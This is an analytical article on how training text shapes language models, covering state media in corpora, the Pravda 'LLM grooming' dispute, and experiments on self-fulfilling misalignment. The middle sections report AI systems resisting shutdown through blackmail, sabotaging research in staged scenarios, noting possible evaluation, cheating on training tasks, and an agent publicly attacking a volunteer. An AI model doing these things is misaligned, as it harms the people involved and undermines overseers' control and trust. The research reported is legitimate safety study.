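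| Removes 25 critical articles | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| Both | 160 | 15 | 91% |

The arithmetic is the same as for unequal quality filters, but this selection happens before a crawler collects any text. In this example, removing 25 articles has the same effect as adding 100, but removal is harder to detect because it leaves no trace in the corpus.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, notes that Russian web pages disproportionately give the state's view on topics where the law suppresses other views. The developers filter their Russian text for this reason. The Chinese studies mostly measure added text, because nobody can count the articles that people were afraid to write.

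### Scripted news in the training text

For the first study, Waight and colleagues collected 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents (1.64 percent) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

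Most of the matching pages share passages with an article rather than reprinting it whole, and only 12 percent come from a known government or news site. Two research assistants judged 86 and 95 percent of the weakest matches to involve copying, so the overlap is rarely a coincidence, but much of it is standard official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese internet. The announcement from Princeton SPIA (2026), the university's school of public affairs, says scripted news was 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. That figure compares scripted text copied on any site with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio was about 12.

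Commercial developers keep their training text secret, so the second study looked for traces of state-coordinated media in what the models wrote. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of this media, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and checked whether they completed it nearly word for word. The models did so for between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the wording was in the models' training text, but weaker evidence that the scripted articles were, because some of the phrases are strings of party slogans that officials often repeat elsewhere.

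### What scripted news does to a model

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers started with Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They continued pretraining separate copies, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or general web pages without state-coordinated text. They gave every version the same English post-training and asked it 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version without the extra pretraining.

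After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable than before almost 80 percent of the time. This figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a model that became very slightly more favourable on every question would score 100 percent. But some of the changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflects "people's democracy".

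The experiment probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in a commercial corpus. The model was trained on them last, when training text tends to have the most influence, and it had seen hardly any other Chinese text. A replication with the newer Llama 3.1 partly addresses the lack of other Chinese text, but it also trained the model on the articles last. Waight and colleagues describe the result only as a plausible mechanism because they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

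### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media in Chinese, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which language each was originally in. On average, 75.3 percent of them chose the answer originally in Chinese when the question was about China, and 52.8 percent did when it was about something else, which is close to chance.

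A larger version of the test used language models to judge the answers. They rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable 72.6 percent of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

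The fifth study found the same difference with questions from real users, including 822 ChatGPT prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. In a sample of Chinese ChatGPT conversations, half of the political requests were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or something for work, and 30 percent were for information or an opinion. So a slant in the model's answers could end up in documents that people share under their own names.

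The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its official language. Four models answered about 134 questions per country, in English and in the official language. The less free a country's press was on the World Press Freedom Index, the more the answers in its official language tended to favour its government compared with the answers in English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the official language were slightly less favourable.

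These tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated the main tests on models available when the paper appeared. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, gives results for nine of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with six models judging the answers. Every model still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. Across 38 countries, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much answers in the national language favour the government. Good Authority, a political science website, shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5 alone.

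The newer models also completed many more of the state-media phrases, but according to *Memorization Evidence*, they received different instructions and were allowed longer answers, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The new audits leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. *Cross-National Audit* gives refusal rates from 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5 to 33.6 percent for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the models are compared on slightly different sets of questions.

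A small difference between a model's answers in two languages can mean that the model is even-handed or that it is slanted in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers were more favourable to China than its English ones only 59 percent of the time, because its English answers praise China too. *Cross-Model Audit* compares the models with one another within each language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most favourable to China in both.

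### Other explanations

People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do, and this could explain part of the results. In the Llama experiment, general Chinese web pages made the answers somewhat more favourable, but other state-controlled news had a larger effect and scripted news the largest, even though the two kinds of news covered similar topics. National pride alone also doesn't explain why the national language made so little difference in countries with a free press. People in tightly controlled countries may still sincerely view their governments more favourably, but censorship may be part of the reason they do.

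English may also be an unusual baseline, since so much of the world's criticism of authoritarian governments is in English. When Waight and colleagues used Spanish or Chinese as the baseline instead, the pattern across countries held for every model except Claude Sonnet, which did not show it against Chinese. A general tendency to sound warmer in some languages doesn't explain the pattern either, because questions about the United States and China did not produce it in the same languages. Translation is not a likely cause, because it should have affected answers about Britain and the United States too, and the language models that judged every pair in both languages found no clear pattern in those answers.

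Post-training is the hardest explanation to exclude. It can't explain the Llama results, because every version received the same post-training. But a company might have made its commercial model more deferential in Chinese, for instance through the raters it hired for Chinese answers, and none of the six studies can separate this from the effect of the corpus. The study of 37 countries makes deliberate tuning less likely, because American companies would have had to favour governments in Turkmen, Tajik and Vietnamese roughly in proportion to how little press freedom each country has. The evidence supports an effect of state media on commercial models, but only the Llama experiment shows cause and effect.

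### Why the national language matters most

One reason is that what a model learns from a text affects its answers most in languages that share tokens with that text. After training on scripted news in simplified Chinese, Llama changed most in Chinese, then in Japanese, whose writing partly overlaps with Chinese, and less in Korean, whose writing overlaps less. Another possible reason is that models predict text by guessing its author, and a question in Chinese is evidence that the surrounding text comes from the Chinese-language internet, where official phrasing is common.

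A government also controls a larger share of the text in a language when few people write that language elsewhere. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, by Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), measures this share for state media around the world. They matched the web addresses of state-owned or state-influenced outlets against two large open corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and collected 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million without the pages repeated in successive crawls. The outlets range from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC to government-controlled ones. The last column is the product of the paper's two published percentages.

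| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets | Controlled share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

The figure of a tenth for the Uyghur web covers state media from every country, not only China. It includes the US Agency for Global Media, which has been classed as state-controlled since its label changed in 2025. That agency funds Radio Free Asia, which has published news in Uyghur that is critical of Beijing. A model's Uyghur training text may therefore contain the messages of two rival governments and little else about politics.

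Li and colleagues found that state media account for only 0.2 percent of Chinese-language pages. But they count pages by web address, which misses copies on other sites, and most of the scripted text in CulturaX was on those other sites. The two results come from different corpora, but they suggest that counting by address can greatly understate how far official text spreads.

In English, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, mostly because independent state broadcasters fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 percent of all English pages. Controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent, and state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent. Most of the change came after mid-2024, and Li and colleagues attribute it to publishers that told crawlers not to collect their pages. A government can thus gain influence over a corpus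 without publishing more if other publishers withdraw.

A government can influence a model in this way without thinking about AI. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been an unintended by-product of efforts to persuade people. They also found signs that public health agencies' vaccination schedules have a similar effect, which may well be useful.

### Learning a claim and looking it up

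Many chatbots can also search the web before they answer, which is called retrieval. The chatbot's software adds text from the pages it finds to the model's context, and the model writes an answer from that text without any change to its parameters. If a false article disappears from the search results, it no longer affects new answers, whereas a claim learned in training stays in the model until somebody retrains it. Answers based on retrieval also often include a link the user can check. Answers based on training usually don't, so a reader can't tell that a sentence about Chinese democracy goes back to a government script.

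State media have some of the same advantages in retrieval as in training. FDD (2026), an American think tank, points out that chatbots often send users to state media because these outlets are free to read, while prominent Western ones charge for access and mostly block AI companies' crawlers.

Li and colleagues tested how retrieved text affects models' answers to 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, asked in the languages of the countries that claim them. Answers differed most between languages when the model received only English-language state media from the country whose language the question was in. When the model received articles from all the claimants, its answers were more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia, the study's standard of accuracy. The four models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old, and Li and colleagues have not yet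 repeated the test with newer ones.

### The Pravda network

The difference between training and retrieval matters in a dispute about Pravda, a network of websites that republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Counts of its sites range from 150 to 190, and they posted 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The suspected tactic became known as "LLM grooming". A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

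NewsGuard wrote that the Pravda network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data" (quoted in Meduza, 2025). The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* turned this into a claim about training data. But a chatbot finding a Pravda article through a search engine is not evidence that the network influenced its training data.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested another explanation, data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever else exists. In April 2025 they put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, repeating each question 32 times across the four chatbots and two countries.

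| Type of question | Answers | Answers that cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that major media have debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions adapted from NewsGuard's | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda articles | 160 | 20 |

Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and four of those used a Pravda link as support. Most of the other answers that cited the network warned that its claims were unverified or came from known disinformation sites, though about a third presented them as part of "conflicting reports". Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found few other sources. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

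None of the 96 answers about well-known claims linked to the Pravda network, which is good evidence that volume alone doesn't get the network cited on topics that others cover. However, the test was small and used only English questions. It also doesn't show what the network's owners intend, because a propagandist could deliberately fill a data void, or create one by inventing an event that nobody else has reported. A NewsGuard editor argues in Lawfare that chatbots' failures come both from false stories that have spread widely and from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

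Scarcity seems to matter in training too, since Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence in languages with little other text. But neither NewsGuard's test nor the one with 416 answers shows whether Pravda articles have changed any model's parameters. To find out, researchers would have to ask models, with web search switched off, about claims that appear only on the network's sites.

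## Do stories and articles about AI change how AI systems behave?

Most people who write about AI aren't trying to influence a language model, but their writing ends up in the training corpus anyway. The corpus includes decades of fiction in which machines turn on their makers, and more recent research papers, news reports and forum arguments about systems that deceive their users or resist being switched off. Reporting bias applies here too, since few stories are about computers that shut down when asked. The developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin answered in German when given that role, and a model told that it is an AI might similarly behave the way AIs behave in its training text.

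### The hypothesis

A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users don't want. "Self-fulfilling misalignment" is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to produce it. Alex Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) gives the example of a blog post arguing that powerful models will probably have bad goals. A powerful model that learns to predict this post may become more likely to adopt bad goals. The idea draws on earlier essays about models as simulators of characters, such as a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus.

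Turner asked for experiments, first on a small scale and then at a large company. In the comments on his essay, a reader suggested finetuning a small model on gloomy texts about AI. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that scattering such texts through the pretraining data would be more interesting. That is a stricter test, because finetuning gives the texts an advantage by putting them at the end of training. Turner has called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

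### Four models with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the stricter test on four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The training text was mostly the same for all four models, but differed in what it contained about AI.

The researchers trained the first model on the ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove documents about AI. They excluded any document that contained a name such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or a word like "robot" together with a word like "dangerous". This removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining text and 7.9 percent of the midtraining text. One excluded document was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on networking. The researchers filled the gaps by repeating some of the remaining documents.

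The third and fourth models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of their tokens. Language models wrote these documents to match 2,671 of the test questions, each of which gives an AI a choice between a good action and a bad one. For each question, the third model got about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose badly, and the fourth got about 2,800 in which it chose well. The documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, passages of science fiction and summaries of films.

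For example, the question about designing a successor comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, in which a fictional system called Agent-4 has to work out how to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4. The bad examples for this question would show an AI making its successor secretly loyal to itself.

The researchers also held back 1,503 questions based on a textbook about AI safety and generated no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last two columns show the models after identical supervised finetuning and DPO, with instructions that described each as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

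| Text about AI | Main questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Main questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Ordinary, plus bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Ordinary, plus good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions, for which no documents existed. The bad examples added 6 percentage points on the main questions and nothing on the held-out ones.

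A model that guessed at random would choose the bad action half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 percent could reflect confusion as much as bad intentions. The second model's rate fell to 31 percent, but it should have moved towards 50 percent if removing text about AI had only made the model more ignorant. This is the best evidence in the experiment that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse, though it rests on one training run per model because each run cost about $35,000.

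The bad examples had a much larger effect when they came late. Tice and colleagues also trained versions with the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens after it. With bad examples in midtraining, the base model chose the bad action 67 percent of the time on the main questions and 60 percent on the held-out ones. With bad examples after midtraining, the rates were 74 and 68 percent. All these rates are well above chance, though these versions had about a tenth as much synthetic text as the third model. So documents about misbehaving AI can make a model predict misbehaviour, including in situations the documents don't describe.

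After post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout its training surprisingly did better than both the ordinary model and the filtered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training, as other researchers have found with toxic language. But the models that saw the bad examples late still chose the bad action about 42 percent of the time on the main questions after post-training, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model that saw bad examples throughout had also started choosing the bad action less often early in midtraining, while it was still receiving those examples, and nobody has a clear explanation for that.

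Two other models also scored low without being trained on the good examples. With the same instructions, the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models chose the bad action on 8 and 13 percent of the main questions, close to the fourth model's 9 percent. They had far more training overall, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that the gap in the table partly reflects how light the experimental post-training was.

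### How much a multiple-choice test can show

Tice and colleagues tested their questions on GPT-5.2, which chose the bad action less than 1 percent of the time when answering as a harmless assistant and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the bad answers are recognisably bad, but it also means that a model can get a perfect score by knowing which answer people expect from a good AI. Training on thousands of documents that show the right choice in such dilemmas may teach a model the expected answer without changing much else about it.

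Several of their other results suggest the effect is fairly narrow. The good examples barely changed the models' scores on a questionnaire about ordinary personality traits such as openness and agreeableness. The examples also gave no protection against the side effect seen earlier in models trained to write insecure code. All four models became more generally malicious after training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

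Fiction also did badly. Tice and colleagues tried adding 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion, and another 28,872 stories about an invented being with an admirable character. Neither set worked nearly as well as the documents written for the test questions. One reason may be that most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters. But the researchers acknowledge that the main reason may be that their other documents resembled the test.

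### Why did Claude resort to blackmail?

Anthropic has studied the same question in much larger models. Its work began with its 2025 finding that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes took harmful actions in staged scenarios. In one scenario, a model with the goal of serving American interests reads and answers a company's emails. The emails reveal that a man named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle canceled the wipe.

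Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- The behaviour was a side effect of other training, such as training for skills.
- Safety training had not covered situations like this one, so Claude fell back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it expected of an AI because of its pretraining text.

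They now think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools such as an email account. When they gave experimental models more reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, the models' behaviour improved, which one would not expect if this kind of training were causing the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues' other evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In a scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved far more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude, though the rate for "Claude" was still quite high. They think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and relies more on how AIs typically behave in stories when the AI is less like the Claude character that post-training shaped.

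A simple formula helps to separate the parts of this explanation. Suppose the model continues the scenario as the trained Claude character with probability w, and otherwise as some AI from a story. If these two characters misbehave at rates c and s, the overall rate is

w·c + (1 − w)·s

With c at 2 percent and s at 70 percent, the overall rate is about 9 percent when w is 0.9 and 36 percent when w is 0.5. These invented numbers illustrate how an unfamiliar name could raise the rate by lowering w. A developer could respond by raising w, so that the trained character appears in more situations, or by lowering s, so that the model predicts better behavior from AIs in general. Lowering s to 20 percent would reduce the rate at w = 0.5 from 36 to 11 percent.

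### Stories, documents and reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to make a base model misbehave less by training it on stories about an AI that behaves in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should think and act. A model wrote the stories, which were obviously fictional and did not focus on blackmail. After training on 14 million tokens of them and then on ordinary chats, the base model misbehaved significantly less in the staged scenarios than one trained without the stories.

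Kutasov and colleagues then combined stories with a larger collection of documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The best version cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. More text helped, at least up to about 350 million tokens. Adding some 12,000 stories in which an AI handles criticism calmly or sets reasonable boundaries reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They aren't sure that these psychological themes matter, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

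This success with fiction seems to conflict with the poor results from the rewritten novels. However, the models differ greatly in size, and so does the content of the stories. Anthropic's stories explain why the AI makes its decisions, whereas the kind AI in the rewritten novels is often a minor character. The tests also differ. If Claude treats the blackmail scenario as a story, then fiction resembles that test more closely than it resembles a multiple-choice question.

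A separate set of experiments used example conversations instead of documents. Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved 22 percent of the time, averaged over three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). This figure isn't comparable with the 65 percent above, which covers only blackmail. The researchers generated about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant is tempted to misbehave in nearly the same situation and resists. Training on them reduced the rate only to 15 percent.

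The researchers then generated new answers with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. In these answers, the assistant more often explained which values were at stake instead of just ignoring the opportunity to cheat. The rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with 85 million tokens of such examples. Results were similar when the researchers used the same number of conversations of each kind, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

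A set of 3 million tokens of different conversations worked as well as those 85 million. In these, it is the user who faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. One user, who protects a power grid against hackers, asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. So the quality of the reasoning in the answers mattered a great deal, and it wasn't enough for a conversation to be about ethics.

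### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

These experiments show that adding examples of good AI behaviour helps, and helps more when the examples include reasons, but they do not show that science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned" its expectations of AI from science fiction. Anthropic was more confident in its public statements. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company attributed the behaviour primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, goes further and treats it as settled that Claude acts like the AIs in the stories when it falls back on its training data.

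This inference is weak because a remedy can work without addressing the cause. Stories about good AIs would lower s in the formula regardless of where the bad expectations came from. The advice conversations worked extremely well even though they contain no stories about good or evil AIs, and it would be odd to conclude from this that Claude resorted to blackmail because it had read too little advice.

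The name experiment has the same limitation. It shows that Claude's good behaviour depends partly on the Claude character, but not which texts shaped the behaviour that appears without it. Those texts might be novels about rebellious computers, research papers and forum posts about AI risk, or texts that aren't about AI at all. In many human dramas, a character who is about to lose everything discovers that an enemy is having an affair, and readers can guess that blackmail will follow. A model that is good at continuing stories might predict the same, whoever the character is.

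Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a large model, one without any fiction about dangerous AI, and putting both through the blackmail scenario. The filtered model of Tice and colleagues is the closest existing test, and its lower rate supports the general hypothesis. But their filter also removed research, journalism and anything that mentioned an AI company, and technical terms such as "machine learning" were among its most frequent triggers. Their models were also too small for scenarios in which an AI reads emails and makes plans. Comparing Anthropic's stories with an equal number about good people, or about AIs that do nothing remarkable, would be cheaper and would at least show whether the stories' effect depends on the AI in them.

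Some other evidence suggests that such documents can change what a model concludes about its own character. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became misaligned more broadly. Standard safety training restored good behaviour in chats, but not in tasks where the model acted on its own. The broader misalignment disappeared when the researchers used documents to break the association between this kind of cheating and being bad. This supports a role for the pretraining prior, but that prior is about cheaters in general and isn't specific to stories about AI.

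### The trouble with staged scenarios

Critics also doubt that the blackmail is good evidence of how AI systems behave outside the laboratory. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Researchers who want a vivid result will build a scenario that is likely to produce one. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a related complaint about an older test, in which GPT-4 supposedly tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle designed to keep robots out. The essay calls the popular version of that story "wildly misleading" and argues that such stories reveal more about people than about language models.

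Anthropic's researchers accept part of this criticism. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe newer scenarios and warn that they searched for failures, often adjusting the details to the models they were testing. A model may also behave differently if it identifies the situation as a possible test. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 11 of 20 runs, and in 12 of the 20 it wrote that the situation might be an evaluation. It sabotaged the project only slightly more often in the runs where it wrote this, but 20 runs are too few to show whether identifying a possible test affected its behavior.

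If Anthropic's explanation is right, the staging is a more serious problem than usual, because a scenario that reads like a thriller would measure what a model expects to happen in thrillers, and ordinary office work might never bring out the same behaviour. But real situations can be dramatic too. Lynch and colleagues mention an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project, to pressure him into changing his mind. Nobody had staged this, though it doesn't show where the agent's behaviour came from.

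### Later tests

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) later tested how reliably documents can shape a model's behaviour. They gave models synthetic documents about the principles the models were supposed to follow. Two models given different documents could end up with different values even when their later training was identical. This fits Anthropic's results, but several of the same researchers worked on both projects.

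In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested the method independently and found it much more fragile. They invented a world in which a model chooses crews for trading ships. One version of the model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the two motives lead to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second chose profit 92 percent of the time. The documents had evidently determined what each model learned from the same examples.

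The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the second chose profit 46 percent of the time. But in conversation, the first model endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Describing good behaviour was also a weak substitute for showing it. In another experiment, the documents covered all seven rules of the charter, but the later examples demonstrated only five. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone following them. This matters because developers hope to use such documents for situations they can't demonstrate in advance. Baines and colleagues point out that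 they had to reconstruct their methods from public information, and that AI companies may have better ones.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) follows up on the four-model experiment. Documents about well-behaved AI reportedly helped in chats and in some, but not all, tests where a model acts on its own. In most settings, documents about misbehaving AI reportedly helped just as much, although a model that simply imitated the AIs in its training text should have become worse. Both kinds of document may teach a model to recognise the choice between good and bad behaviour, with post-training then teaching it which to prefer. That would also explain why the third of the four models improved so much after post-training, but not why the models that saw bad examples late remained worse than the ordinary one.

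Some readers of *AI 2027* objected that publishing the scenario could help bring it about. The AI Futures Project replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The evidence so far gives people little reason to avoid writing about the dangers of AI. Adding good examples to the training corpus reduced bad choices far more than removing nearly a tenth of the corpus did, and developers can add them without asking anyone to stop writing. This might change with more capable systems. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has warned that the problem could become far worse once models class themselves as superhuman AIs, because they seem to have learned much more negative expectations about such AIs.

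## How much of what was learned survives post-training?

Tice and colleagues gave identical post-training to models that differed only in what their pretraining text said about AI, and the models still behaved differently afterward. But Baines and colleagues needed only 164 contrary examples to overturn most of what a model had learned from 190 million tokens of documents. The effect of post-training on a model's probabilities helps explain how both results can be true.

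### What the later training changes

Supervised finetuning uses the same loss as pretraining, usually computed only on the answers in the example conversations. If those answers always present both sides of the childcare question, the model becomes more likely to answer that way. But the loss doesn't reward forgetting how a trade-union newsletter would argue, so the model may well retain that knowledge without using it.

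Preference feedback starts from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Developers often use these to train a reward model, which gives an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It learns scores that fit the comparisons according to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

so a lead of one point means that raters should choose A about 73 percent of the time. The developers then train the assistant to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the model it was before. The ideal result is

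new probability of y = old probability of y · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

where β sets how much the score counts against the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same result without a separate reward model.

Suppose a reward model gives 3 points to balanced answers about free childcare and none to one-sided answers, and β is 1.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 60% | 21% |
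| Against | 30% | 10% |
| Both sides | 10% | 69% |

Balanced answers now dominate because their weight has grown by a factor of exp(3), or about 20. But answers in favour are still twice as common as answers against, so a user who insists on a one-sided answer would get the old two-to-one split. A little training can be enough here because balanced answers were already fairly probable. By the same formula, an answer that started at one in a million would need about 14 points to reach even odds. Real training only approximates this result, and it can also change answers that nobody scored, since all answers depend on the same parameters.

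### Reward models that prefer love or freedom

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have adapted to score an assistant's responses, so pretraining could influence the assistant a second time, through those scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for this in ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked each model 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each question, they had the model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, then ranked the tokens.

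To infer values from the rankings, they used a list of 263 words that experts had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. In answers to the positive questions, agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models than in the Gemma-based ones, and communion words ranked lower. The pattern reversed in answers about the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just a habit of using certain words.

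The preference is relative, because even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their top ten tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five and none. A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. The Gemma-based models ranked loyalty words higher than the Llama-based ones did both as the best thing and as the worst, which can't simply mean that they value loyalty more.

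Christian and colleagues found the same contrast between agency and communion in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, both before and after the companies' own post-training. They also used the formula above in reverse to calculate the reward that would change one model into another. Apart from a constant, this reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. They weighted the ratio so that tokens neither model would use didn't count. For a change from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, the token with the highest reward was "Freedom" and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that they tried, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

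Existing reward models may also differ in their preference data, so the researchers trained their own from the chat versions of the same two small models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to offset most of the difference, and even that many did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Gemma or Llama. Another team's Gemma- and Llama-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text.

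These experiments show that the starting model affects the result even when the preference data stay the same. They can't show which texts made Llama favour freedom, because neither company has published its corpus and the two models differ in other ways too. Christian and colleagues also didn't use their reward models to train assistants, so the effect on a finished assistant can only be inferred from one-word answers.

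### A pull back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader claim that language models are elastic, meaning that they resist being moved away from their pretraining tendencies and return to them when disturbed by further training.

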